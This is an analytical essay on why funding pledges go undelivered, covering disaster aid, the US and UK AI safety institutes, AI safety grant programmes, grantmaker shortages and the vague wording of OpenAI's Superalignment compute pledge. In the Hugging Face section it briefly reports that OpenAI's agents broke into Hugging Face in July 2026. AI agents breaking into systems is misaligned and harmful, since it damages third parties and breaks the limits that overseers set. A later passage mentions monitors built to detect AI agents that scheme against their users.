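Natural disasters offer many tests of whether a crisis leads to reform, and the results are discouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' scores, from one to five, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning and preparedness. Countries that suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011, compared with their own past, had not improved their scores more than other countries by 2011–2015. The relationship was very weak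 and, if anything, slightly negative. The scores are self-reported and cover policy, not spending, and a country that is busy rebuilding may have little capacity left for prevention. Still, the result counts against the idea that disasters produce reform more or less automatically.

News coverage seems to prompt governments to announce aid. Three researchers interviewed 30 senior policymakers in 16 large donor countries, according to City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021). They concluded that intense national coverage leads the public, civil society groups and elected officials to press a government, which then announces extra emergency aid whether or not the crisis merits it. An announcement can relieve that pressure immediately, but the payment comes later, when fewer people are following the crisis.

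### Money promised after disasters and epidemics

*Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* suggests that pledges made at the peak of media attention may go unpaid, take a long time to arrive or replace aid that donors had already promised. An ideal test of this hypothesis would follow each pledge month by month and compare the payments with the news coverage. The studies below measure payments or coverage, but not both.

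*Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2026) combined disaster records up to 2021 with the aid that 20 donor governments committed to 189 recipients. It compared each donor's commitments to the same country in years with and without a disaster. A disaster raised commitments by about 69%. The increase was largest at first and was no longer statistically detectable after five years.

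The exact percentage is sensitive to the method used. The researchers replaced years of zero aid with a value of one before taking logarithms, so the result depends heavily on donors that went from giving nothing to giving something. The increase itself also appeared under several other methods.

Their test of payment speed is more relevant to pledges. They found no evidence that donors turned commitments into payments faster in the first three years after a disaster than at other times. For the period from the disaster to the following year, their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.99, which means the estimate was in the opposite direction. Payments may even have been slower, although the researchers claim only that they found no acceleration. A surge of promises with no matching surge in payments is consistent with fading attention, but slow paperwork would produce the same pattern. The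 data were also national totals, which can't show what happened to any one project.

Case studies give actual delivery rates. Miller's *Haiti reconstruction pledges fall short* covers the first year after the January 2010 earthquake, and Devex's *Sobering Haiti pledges vs actual funding* covers payments up to the end of 2011. The charity Oxfam examined three conferences between 2007 and 2014 where donors pledged money for disaster recovery, and the news agency IPS reported the result. In *A systematic examination of international funding flows*, Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck (2021) tried to add up the money for Ebola from three databases and 23 articles.

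| Pledges | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, for 2010 | $2.01 billion | 63.6% |
| Haiti, by December 2011 | about $8.5 billion | 63% |
| Three recovery conferences, 2007–2014 | varied | 47% on average |
| Ebola | $2.6 billion to over $9 billion for the 2014–15 outbreak | $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion in 2014–2019 |

The two Haiti figures cover different sets of pledges, so comparing them is weak evidence, but the comparison doesn't suggest that payments collapsed in the second year. Arezki and colleagues report worse delivery, writing that donors cancelled a sizeable share of the original $9.9 billion in pledges and paid only half of the rest in the first two years.

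Six governments had paid in full by December 2011, and two of them, Japan and Finland, had slightly exceeded their pledges. Attention to Haiti was presumably falling in all six countries too. But together they had pledged only about $249 million, roughly 3% of the total, and a small sum is easier to find in a budget after attention fades. Elizabeth Ferris, an aid expert whom Miller interviewed, named the loss of pressure after public attention moves on as one cause of slow payment. She also named capacity problems and the Haitian government's inaction, and said that pledges always exceed what donors spend in an emergency.

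Gregory Adams, Oxfam's director of aid effectiveness, told IPS that Oxfam's 47% figure may even be too high. But the figure has no comparison group. Donors might also deliver less than half of what they promise at conferences that get little attention, in which case fading attention would not explain the shortfall.

Records of Ebola funding are too poor to show whether donors paid less than they pledged. Comparing the lowest total for payments with the highest for pledges gives a delivery rate below 28%. Using the lowest total for both gives 96%, and the highest total for payments exceeds every total for pledges. These comparisons also mix figures from different periods. Any single delivery rate quoted for the epidemic therefore depends on the writer's choice of source, which the writer probably doesn't disclose.

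The clearest measurement of media influence concerns private donations. According to *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, an extra minute of nightly television news raised online donations to a typical relief agency by 13.2% of its daily average, and a 700-word story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal raised them by 18.2%. People who donate online pay while they are still moved by the news. A government responding to the same news can only promise to pay, so its interest may fade or its ministers may change before it does.

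### The US institute and its $10 million

In November 2023 political leaders and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. The US government used the occasion to announce an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and write guidance on their safe use. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

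Funding a new federal body normally takes three separate decisions. The president requests a sum in the annual budget. Congress may authorise the body, which gives it a basis in law and sometimes a ceiling on spending. The body receives no money until Congress also passes an appropriation.

In March 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute. The Biden administration requested close to $50 million for the following fiscal year but did not get it. Bills to establish the institute in law failed to pass before that Congress ended. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) again put the allocation at $10 million a year.

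The request falls short of a promise, because a president can't promise money that only Congress can provide, so the difference of almost $40 million a year should not be counted as a delivery gap. More importantly, the institute had $10 million a few months after Bletchley, when interest in AI safety was still high, and it has $10 million now. Fading attention therefore did not shrink this budget, though it may help explain why Congress never raised it.

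The institute's other troubles began after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing the word "safety". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, adopting "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

The centre's leadership also changed quickly. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason.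 The head of NIST has run the centre temporarily since then.

The centre also stopped publishing its research after White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to halt public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' sources described a struggle over who would control model testing. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press.

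The change of administration explains the renamings, the dismissal and the silence far better than fading attention does. Officials were fighting over the centre because powerful new models had made testing more important to them, which doesn't look like the boredom of Downs's fourth stage. But the change of administration can't explain the budget, which Congress had set at the same amount under Biden.

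NIST had money for other AI work. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres run with the nonprofit MITRE, one for manufacturing and one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. That is twice the testing centre's annual allocation, though it may cover several years. Cybersecurity also overlaps with safety, but the announcement still suggests that NIST had changed its AI priorities more than it had lost interest in AI.

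The election and the decline in interest came so close together that the US case alone can't separate their effects. Interest in safety in particular had fallen by early 2025, which may have made it easier for a new administration to drop the word "safety". An administration that expected a public outcry might have kept the old name and perhaps the director.

### The UK institute

Britain also changed governments. The Conservative government launched its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, building on a taskforce it had already given £100 million. Labour won the election of July 2024. The following February, the technology secretary renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had (Kyle, 2025).

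Funding for the British institute continued. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, puts the institute's settlement in the 2025 spending review at £240 million but does not state how many years this covers. The Associated Press puts the US allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound. This matches £240 million spread over four years. Over three years, the settlement would be £80 million a year, more than ten times the American budget.

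These allocations don't show what the institute spent in any particular year. Staffing is better evidence of delivery, because the institute could not have hired people without money. The government reported in January 2026 that the institute had over 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had tested 30 frontier models. The institute also runs the international Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers.

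So a change of governing party does not by itself cause an AI safety institute to lose its funding, and neither does a shift in political language from safety to security. Part of the difference between the two countries probably comes from how they approve spending. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally get its budget through, so a Treasury decision is close to final, whereas an American president's request is a proposal that Congress can change. The initial budgets may matter too. Both were set near the peak of interest, one large and one small, and neither government seems to have moved far from its starting figure since. This fits Downs's claim about institutions that persist better than the idea that governments stop paying when the public loses interest.

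### The cancelled exascale computer

In October 2023, a few weeks before the summit, the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, a machine that can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. The project was to cost about £800 million. It was a pledge to science in general, so only part of the machine would have served AI safety research.

Labour cancelled the exascale project in August 2024, about a month after taking office. Ministers said the previous government had announced it without setting aside the money. SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the government decided to extend the life of Archer2, the existing national supercomputer at Edinburgh. That June the government committed £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, but its later progress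 report does not describe the new machine as exascale. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees the AI Security Institute dedicated access to public compute, though not necessarily on the new Edinburgh machine.

Fading attention is a poor explanation for the cancellation. Ten months is a short time for an issue to go through Downs's cycle, and the decision came right after an election. The revival was part of a plan for economic growth and did not follow a new scare about AI.

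The change of government explains the timing of the cancellation, but by Labour's account the Conservatives had never set money aside for the project. If so, it would have been in trouble under them too, and the election only exposed the problem. But new governments have an interest in blaming their predecessors, and Labour could have found the money in August 2024, as it did ten months later. The science department's pre-election budget plans would largely show whether Labour cut a funded commitment or cancelled a pledge that had never been funded.

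Attention may still have played a part at the beginning. A government about to host the world's first AI safety summit had good reason to announce an impressive computer before it had found the money. On that reading, the pledge failed because high attention encouraged a promise that no budget supported, and the later decline in attention mattered little.

So far, the commitment has been delayed by about 20 months and the sum is £50 million smaller. This will become a shortfall only if the new machine never arrives or is much weaker than the one first promised.

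### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which should have focused governments' attention on AI safety as much as any event could. OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff and compute within months, and by early September OpenAI had pledged a billion dollars' worth of support for cyberdefence.

The US government also reacted, but mostly without money. Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. He also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, and members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing. In November the centre still had its $10 million, no permanent leader and no public reports. It had stopped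 publishing by June, before the attack, and did not resume afterwards.

Four months is too short to conclude that the attack had no effect on funding. A company can reassign engineers in a week, but Congress works on a budget for most of a year, and the budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026 was already well into preparation when the attack happened. Some observers told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear it will let the administration alter or suppress the centre's findings, in which case extra money would buy less independent testing than the same sum would have before.

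Britain's £240 million settlement dates from 2025, so it can't reflect the attack either. The fiscal year 2028 request, due in Congress in early 2027, will be the first American budget request prepared almost entirely after July 2026. Congress could add money to a spending bill sooner, and that would be the earliest evidence that the attack had changed more than the government's language.

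## Too few researchers, grantees and grantmakers

A funder that has the money and intends to pay it can still leave a pledge unfulfilled because it can't find enough good work to support. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new funding that the field and its funders can turn into useful work within a given time. AI safety employed only about 400 people in 2022, and its largest philanthropic funder has since raised its spending much faster than the workforce has grown. If limited absorptive capacity explains the delivery gaps, funders are holding money back because they would waste much of it by paying faster.

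Pledged money may go undelivered because the field has too few trained researchers, too few organisations that can take a grant, hire staff and run a project, or too few grantmakers, the people who find and judge proposals for a funder. Whichever group can handle the least money limits how much is awarded. Suppose a field's researchers could make good use of $400 million this year, its organisations could manage $250 million, and a funder has five grantmakers who can each handle $30 million. The funder will award $150 million. A sixth grantmaker would raise that by $30 million, but more researchers would not change it.

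A funder can hire grantmakers within months but may have to wait years for researchers to train. A funder that blames a shortage of researchers may instead be short of grantmakers. Neither shortage explains an undelivered pledge when a capable team is already waiting, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers were when executives refused their requests for compute.

### Why extra money can raise salaries more than output

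Most research money goes to paying people. If the number of qualified people barely changes when pay rises, employers with new money mostly bid against each other for the same staff. Economists measure how supply responds to pay with the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $150,000 each, and funders double its total salary budget to $300 million. If the number of researchers, L, grows in proportion to w^ε, where w is pay, then doubling the budget wL multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1+ε)) and their pay by 2^(1/(1+ε)).

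| Elasticity (ε) | Researchers afterwards | Average pay afterwards | New money spent per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $300,000 | no extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $238,000 | $577,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | $212,000 | $362,000 |
| 4 | 1,741 | $172,000 | $202,000 |

If the salary elasticity of researcher supply is 0.5, each extra researcher costs funders nearly four times the old salary, because more than half of the new money goes to raises for existing researchers.

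Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this pattern in the US. Using national survey data on wages, he estimated that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the findings, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get these raises. A general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too, so this contrast supports his explanation. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. He also argued that government spending crowds out private research, because firms without federal money must pay the higher wages too.

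Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, whose work The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes, later found more encouraging results in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in individual French firms. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and the increase came from additional research jobs as well as higher labour costs. This contradicts Goolsbee on crowding out, but pay could still rise sharply at first, before people have had time to retrain or change jobs.

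AI safety organizations compete with AI companies for researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how it encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for higher salaries to compete for talent. Some of that money will not add researchers, although it may stop some from leaving. Money for compute avoids this problem because grantees can rent chips without hiring anyone new.

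Rising pay by itself would, if anything, close a delivery gap, because a field whose salaries double can spend twice as much money on the same work. The gap appears when a funder sees how little another million would buy and decides to hold it back.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-studied case of funding growing faster than the number of people able to use it is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen put the real increase at 66% (*Be Careful What You Wish For*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2008).

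The NIH had no trouble awarding the money. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995–1998. The number of awards rose by 47%, to 10,393, and the average grant grew by 23% after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. If applicants had run short, the NIH would have had to accept a larger share of them or leave money unspent, which it could not carry into the next year. Sampat (2023) recalls "pressure to get money out the door" in *Doubling Down*. The steady success rate doesn't show that the proposals stayed as good.

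Trained people were harder to find. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, report that biomedical scientists' pay rose relative to pay in other careers open to biology and chemistry graduates, as Goolsbee would have predicted, and that employment rose too. A biomedical doctorate typically takes more than five years, so American universities could not train new scientists in time, and laboratories relied heavily on postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) who had trained abroad. Students did respond to the boom, as a 1% rise in relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more enrolment, and each additional NIH-funded place with about one more student the same year. Many of these students graduated just as the budget stopped growing.

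It is less clear what the money bought. Sampat calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". Freeman and Van Reenen note that biomedical publications from US laboratories kept rising after 1999 but did not accelerate much. Hur and colleagues used survey responses from 3,669 postdocs in 1995, 2001 and 2003, and found that postdocs stayed longer in their temporary jobs without publishing significantly more. But total output still rises if there are more postdocs and each publishes as much as before, and a 2003 survey came too early to capture most of the work that the last increases paid for.

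But the shortage of trained researchers did not stop the payments. The NIH had an established review system, thousands of experienced applicants and a yearly deadline, so the shortage instead raised wages and perhaps lowered quality. This weakens the claim that a lack of researchers is enough to leave a pledge unpaid.

AI safety funders have less of this machinery and are growing faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be roughly a sixfold rise in two years, while the NIH's budget took five years to double.

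### The AI Safety Fund

The companies and philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund promised more than $10 million before anyone had set up a process for awarding it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund on 25 October 2023 through their joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian Institute promised a call for proposals "within the next few months".

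The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, without an open call. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on methods of testing advanced models. Open calls were to follow. The call for biosecurity research, Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), is dated November 2024, about thirteen months after the fund was announced. It closed in January 2025, as did calls on cybersecurity and AI agents.

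In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. On 11 December 2025 the forum named 11 grantees that had received more than $5 million between them, an average of at least $450,000 each. They included the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University and Apollo Research, which was building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

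Twenty-six months passed between the announcements of the fund and of its first openly recruited grantees, including 11 months after the applications were in. The grantees may have been paid somewhat earlier, since the December notice describes the payments as already made.

The fund's administration is a more likely reason the money went undelivered than a shortage of applicants. A shortage can't explain the first year, when nobody could apply, and it poorly explains the next eleven months, when over 100 proposals were on file. Four of the world's richest technology companies relied on an outside organisation to run their grants, which closed before the round was finished. The companies could presumably have paid for more reviewers.

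The fund still had money left in August 2026, almost three years after its launch, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. At most about $5 million remained, minus whatever the invited grantees received in 2024. The forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. The founders never promised payment dates, but Meridian did promise an open call within a few months, and the call was late.

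### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute ran a much larger round in much less time. Its Alignment Project, with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, took applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week to sort the first applications. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the institute announced the awards on 20 February 2026, less than seven months after applications opened.

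The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. Meanwhile, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average award was about £450,000 (roughly $600,000), about a third more than the average in the AI Safety Fund's open round.

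The project is good evidence against a general shortage of people who want to do this work. One estimate put the AI safety workforce at only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Many of those people worked at AI companies that don't need grants, so a large share of the 800 applications must have come from outside the field. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and physicists at Stanford who want to make AI training more predictable. Unlike new researchers in biomedicine, they did not need five years of training before they could start.

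The shortlist gives a rough idea of how many of the 800 proposals were good. If all 101 shortlisted proposals were worth funding at the average award, the field could have used about £45 million from this one call, £18 million more than it got. If the 41 rejected finalists had serious flaws, the field could have used little more than the £27 million it received. Both figures are tiny compared with the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged for health and AI resilience together.

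### Founders and grantmakers

Funders talk most about a shortage of their own staff. Coefficient Giving wrote in the notice for its 2026 hiring round that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding". Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance, estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer, he wrote, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) reports the same complaint from other major funders and warns that new donations could take years to reach projects.

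Most of these statements come from job advertisements, where employers tend to stress how badly they need applicants. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Spending records are better evidence. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical safety team, wrote in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team's grants had grown from $40 million to over $140 million in a year, while its headcount tripled. The team then had three people investigating grants. He thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before.

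If a shortage of researchers or organisations had limited grantmaking more than a shortage of grantmakers did, the extra staff should have found little more to fund, or only worse projects. Mendel's figures therefore support the view that having too few grantmakers was the main limit on spending. That support is moderate at best, because the managers who decided to hire were also planning to spend more, and Mendel was judging his own team's work.

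Grantmakers matter so much partly because they create some of the projects they fund. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for compute. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal a $1 million grant to attempt something bigger, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software is correct. Muehlhauser says he would like to fund dozens of organisations that don't exist yet, such as a credible project for scoring AI companies. For each, his staff have to find a founder and help set it up, which takes far more time per dollar than answering an application. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a notice from the head of an AI governance grantmaking team, advertises for recruiters to help with the search and offers $5,000 for a successful referral. Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too, but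 argues that more staff time would turn up more of them.

The blogger Scott Alexander, unconvinced, replied to Muehlhauser by naming five existing organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, hires people temporarily and moves millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that worked. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, and that others could use more money well but not well enough to beat Coefficient's other options. He said that some were also waiting in a queue that his staff had no time to reach.

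The queue is a staffing problem, but turning down useful projects that fall below a chosen standard is a decision about quality. The same field can absorb more money in a year if the funder lowers its bar. Coefficient also applies a high bar to its own hiring. Mendel wrote that seriously lowering it would have "diffuse long-term negative effects", though he acknowledged that his team might be making the wrong trade-off.

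Another commenter questioned the arithmetic of the shortage. He assumed about 1,400 people work in AI safety and 50 are full-time grantmakers, which makes 28 workers, or roughly three average-sized organisations, per grantmaker. He thought one person could surely handle more than three grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that it is more useful to count the people who would work in the field if someone funded them. That is fair, but nobody knows how many such people there are, which makes the claimed shortage harder to check.

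Coefficient's behaviour in 2026 suggests that much of the limit lay in its procedures. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also made larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for the research laboratory Redwood Research. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

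Coefficient still describes staff time as the main constraint. But a funder that can multiply its commitments this quickly could probably have paid out more in earlier years too, if it had accepted more risk of bad grants. Whether that would have been wise depends on how the large grants of 2026 turn out. (Coefficient has no delivery gap in the strict sense here. It expected to award about $1 billion in 2026 and looks set to do so.)

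A lack of staff is a more persuasive explanation for a new funder. The OpenAI Foundation reported a single employee in 2024 and had to hire people before it could judge many proposals. That excuses a slow first year, but the excuse weakens with time because the foundation has assets of well over $100 billion and can afford to hire.

### What rejected proposals can show

Every public call for AI safety research with available figures drew far more proposals than the funder accepted. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, a programme of smaller grants for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks, is a third example.

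| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, open round | over 100 | 11 | under 11% | yes |
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | apparently none |
| UK systemic safety grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | unknown |
| NIH, 2003 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% | none to carry over |

These rates are strong evidence against a shortage of applicants. They are little help in judging whether good applicants are scarce, since a funder that rejects 90% of its proposals may do so because 90% are weak.

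Application counts can also overstate the number of people waiting for money. When the NIH budget shrank in real terms after 2003, researchers sent in more proposals because each was less likely to succeed and their laboratories depended on winning a grant. Freeman and Van Reenen report that by 2007, successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. AI safety researchers can likewise send similar proposals to several funders, so adding up the applications in the table would count some people more than once.

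Almost 90,000 people applied for NIH project grants over the five years to 2015, and about 27,500 received one. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* treats the remaining 60,000 or so as unused capacity. This is at least plausible for the NIH, because most of its applicants hold research posts and have published before. It is less plausible for AI safety funds, because anyone can send them a proposal, including people who have never worked on the subject.

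The last column of the table is more informative than the success rates. The Alignment Project seems to have awarded everything it had, so it may have rejected some proposals for lack of money. The AI Safety Fund turned down about nine in ten proposals and kept money in reserve. Either its reviewers thought the next-best proposals were not worth funding, or the fund wanted that money for something else. The first would be evidence of a shortage of good proposals, but only in the few subjects its calls covered.

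Reviewers' scores would be strong evidence of whether a funder lacked money or good proposals. If proposals just below the funding cutoff scored almost as high as those just above it, and the funder had no money left, then money was the limit. If scores dropped sharply at the cutoff and money remained, good proposals were scarce. If money remained and many proposals below the cutoff had high scores, something else caused the delay, perhaps slow contracts or a cautious board. Scores are imperfect, since reviewers disagree and may mark down unfamiliar ideas. But a funder could publish how many proposals its reviewers rated fundable but it did not fund, along with its unspent balance at the time, without naming any applicant.

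A commenter who was angry about applying for safety jobs and fellowships claimed that organisations appeal for more applicants and then reject nearly all of them. When he or others pressed the organisers, he wrote, they said they would have taken everyone eligible if they had had the funding. This is one disappointed person's account, but if it is accurate, money is short at the stage that produces new researchers while other money goes unspent for lack of researchers. Training programmes could show whether he is right by publishing the number of finalists they each turned away for lack of funds.

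### Whether slow payment keeps the field small

A funder that waits for the field to grow before paying out may be withholding the money the field needs to grow. Researchers can't leave their jobs for grants that haven't arrived, and organisations can't hire with money that has only been announced. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory received seed money for a new organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost the researchers.

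The NIH data also suggest this, since student numbers rose with the number of funded places in the same year. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a field can use $100 million this year, and each year of full funding lets it use 40% more the next, roughly the rate at which the AI safety workforce grew between 2022 and 2025. Over five years it can use about $1.09 billion. If the funder instead pays a flat $100 million for the first three years while it waits for better applicants, and the field starts growing only after that, the total is $636 million. Each year the funder could truthfully say that it had paid for everything the field could absorb, even though its own caution caused the difference of more than $450 million.

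Freeman and Van Reenen give the best reason not to rush. When an organisation expands faster, its costs usually rise disproportionately, because it has to train many newcomers at once and settle for worse candidates. If the extra cost grows with the square of the expansion, it is five times as high for adding 100 researchers in one year as for adding 20 a year for five years. A sudden stop does further damage. Adjusted for consumer prices, NIH spending was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004, and much of the burden fell on young researchers who had trained during the boom.

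This argument supports a gradual schedule, which a funder can announce in advance and then keep, but it does not justify a pledge without dates. It is also somewhat weaker if very capable AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient thinks it may, because later safety research may then be worth much less.

The second round of the Alignment Project is a current example of lost continuity. When the AI Security Institute announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date in March. By August, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and promised other academic grants, without giving a reason for the change. Lack of interest is very unlikely to be the reason, since the institute rejected more than 700 applications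 in the first round, but it may have lacked money, or staff to run another competition. The 41 finalists it turned down had already worked with its staff on their plans, and some of them will have taken other work by the time a similar call opens.

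## Vague wording

The AI Security Institute had named a season for the second round of its Alignment Project, so by the end of summer 2026 anyone could see that the round was late. Many larger pledges are too vague for even that check. An outsider can work out what a pledger owes by a given date only by knowing the amount, the base if the amount is a percentage, the period, the recipient, and which kinds of spending count. A pledger who leaves one of these open can deliver much less than the audience expected without plainly breaking a promise. An obvious example is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which has no timetable.

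Vague wording may also reduce what a pledger delivers, as well as making a shortfall harder to prove. A research team has to argue for its chips at budget meetings. If nobody can say how many the company owes it, executives can refuse a request without admitting they are breaking the pledge. On this explanation, commercial pressure or fading interest gives the funder a reason to deliver less, and vague wording makes that easier to do.

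### OpenAI's 20%, clause by clause

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence, its term for AI much smarter than people. Almost every part of that promise has more than one reasonable meaning.

OpenAI gave no unit for "compute", which could be measured in chips, electrical power, hours of use or money. If the unit is chips, a company could hand over the oldest fifth of them and deliver far less than a fifth of its computing capacity, because newer chips do more work.

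"Secured" might cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had contracted to receive later. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, used the wider sense when she wrote that securing compute takes "commitments made years in advance". If a company runs 10,000 chips and has ordered another 15,000, 20% of its secured compute is either 2,000 or 5,000 chips.

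The clearest words in the sentence are "to date", which set July 2023 as the cutoff for the compute being counted. Listeners still missed this. Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, told his podcast audience that OpenAI would give the project 20% of its computational resources, which sounds like a share of everything the company would ever have.

"Over the next four years" could describe when OpenAI would hand over the compute or when OpenAI would acquire it. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests that the 20% would be taken from a much larger total. In the announcement's subtitle, OpenAI applied the four years to solving the problem and gave no period for the 20%. Read alone, the subtitle implies that the researchers would have the full 20% from the start.

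The pledge also left the recipient unclear. OpenAI promised the compute to a research problem, and although it called the Superalignment team its main bet, it also expected "many teams to contribute". Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, was no more definite in an interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), where he described the 20% as going "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". So OpenAI may have delivered more of the compute than the team received. This defence is limited, because OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate from the new team's, and no other team is known to have received the missing chips.

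### Three readings in chips

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The 20% might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical company that has 10,000 chips when it makes the pledge and triples that number every year. Each percentage is a share of all the chips the company has that year, and a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

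| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 | 400,000 |
| 20% each year | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (6.7%) | 2,000 (2.2%) | 2,000 (0.7%) | 8,000 |
| 5% a year | 500 (5%) | 500 (1.7%) | 500 (0.6%) | 500 (0.2%) | 2,000 |
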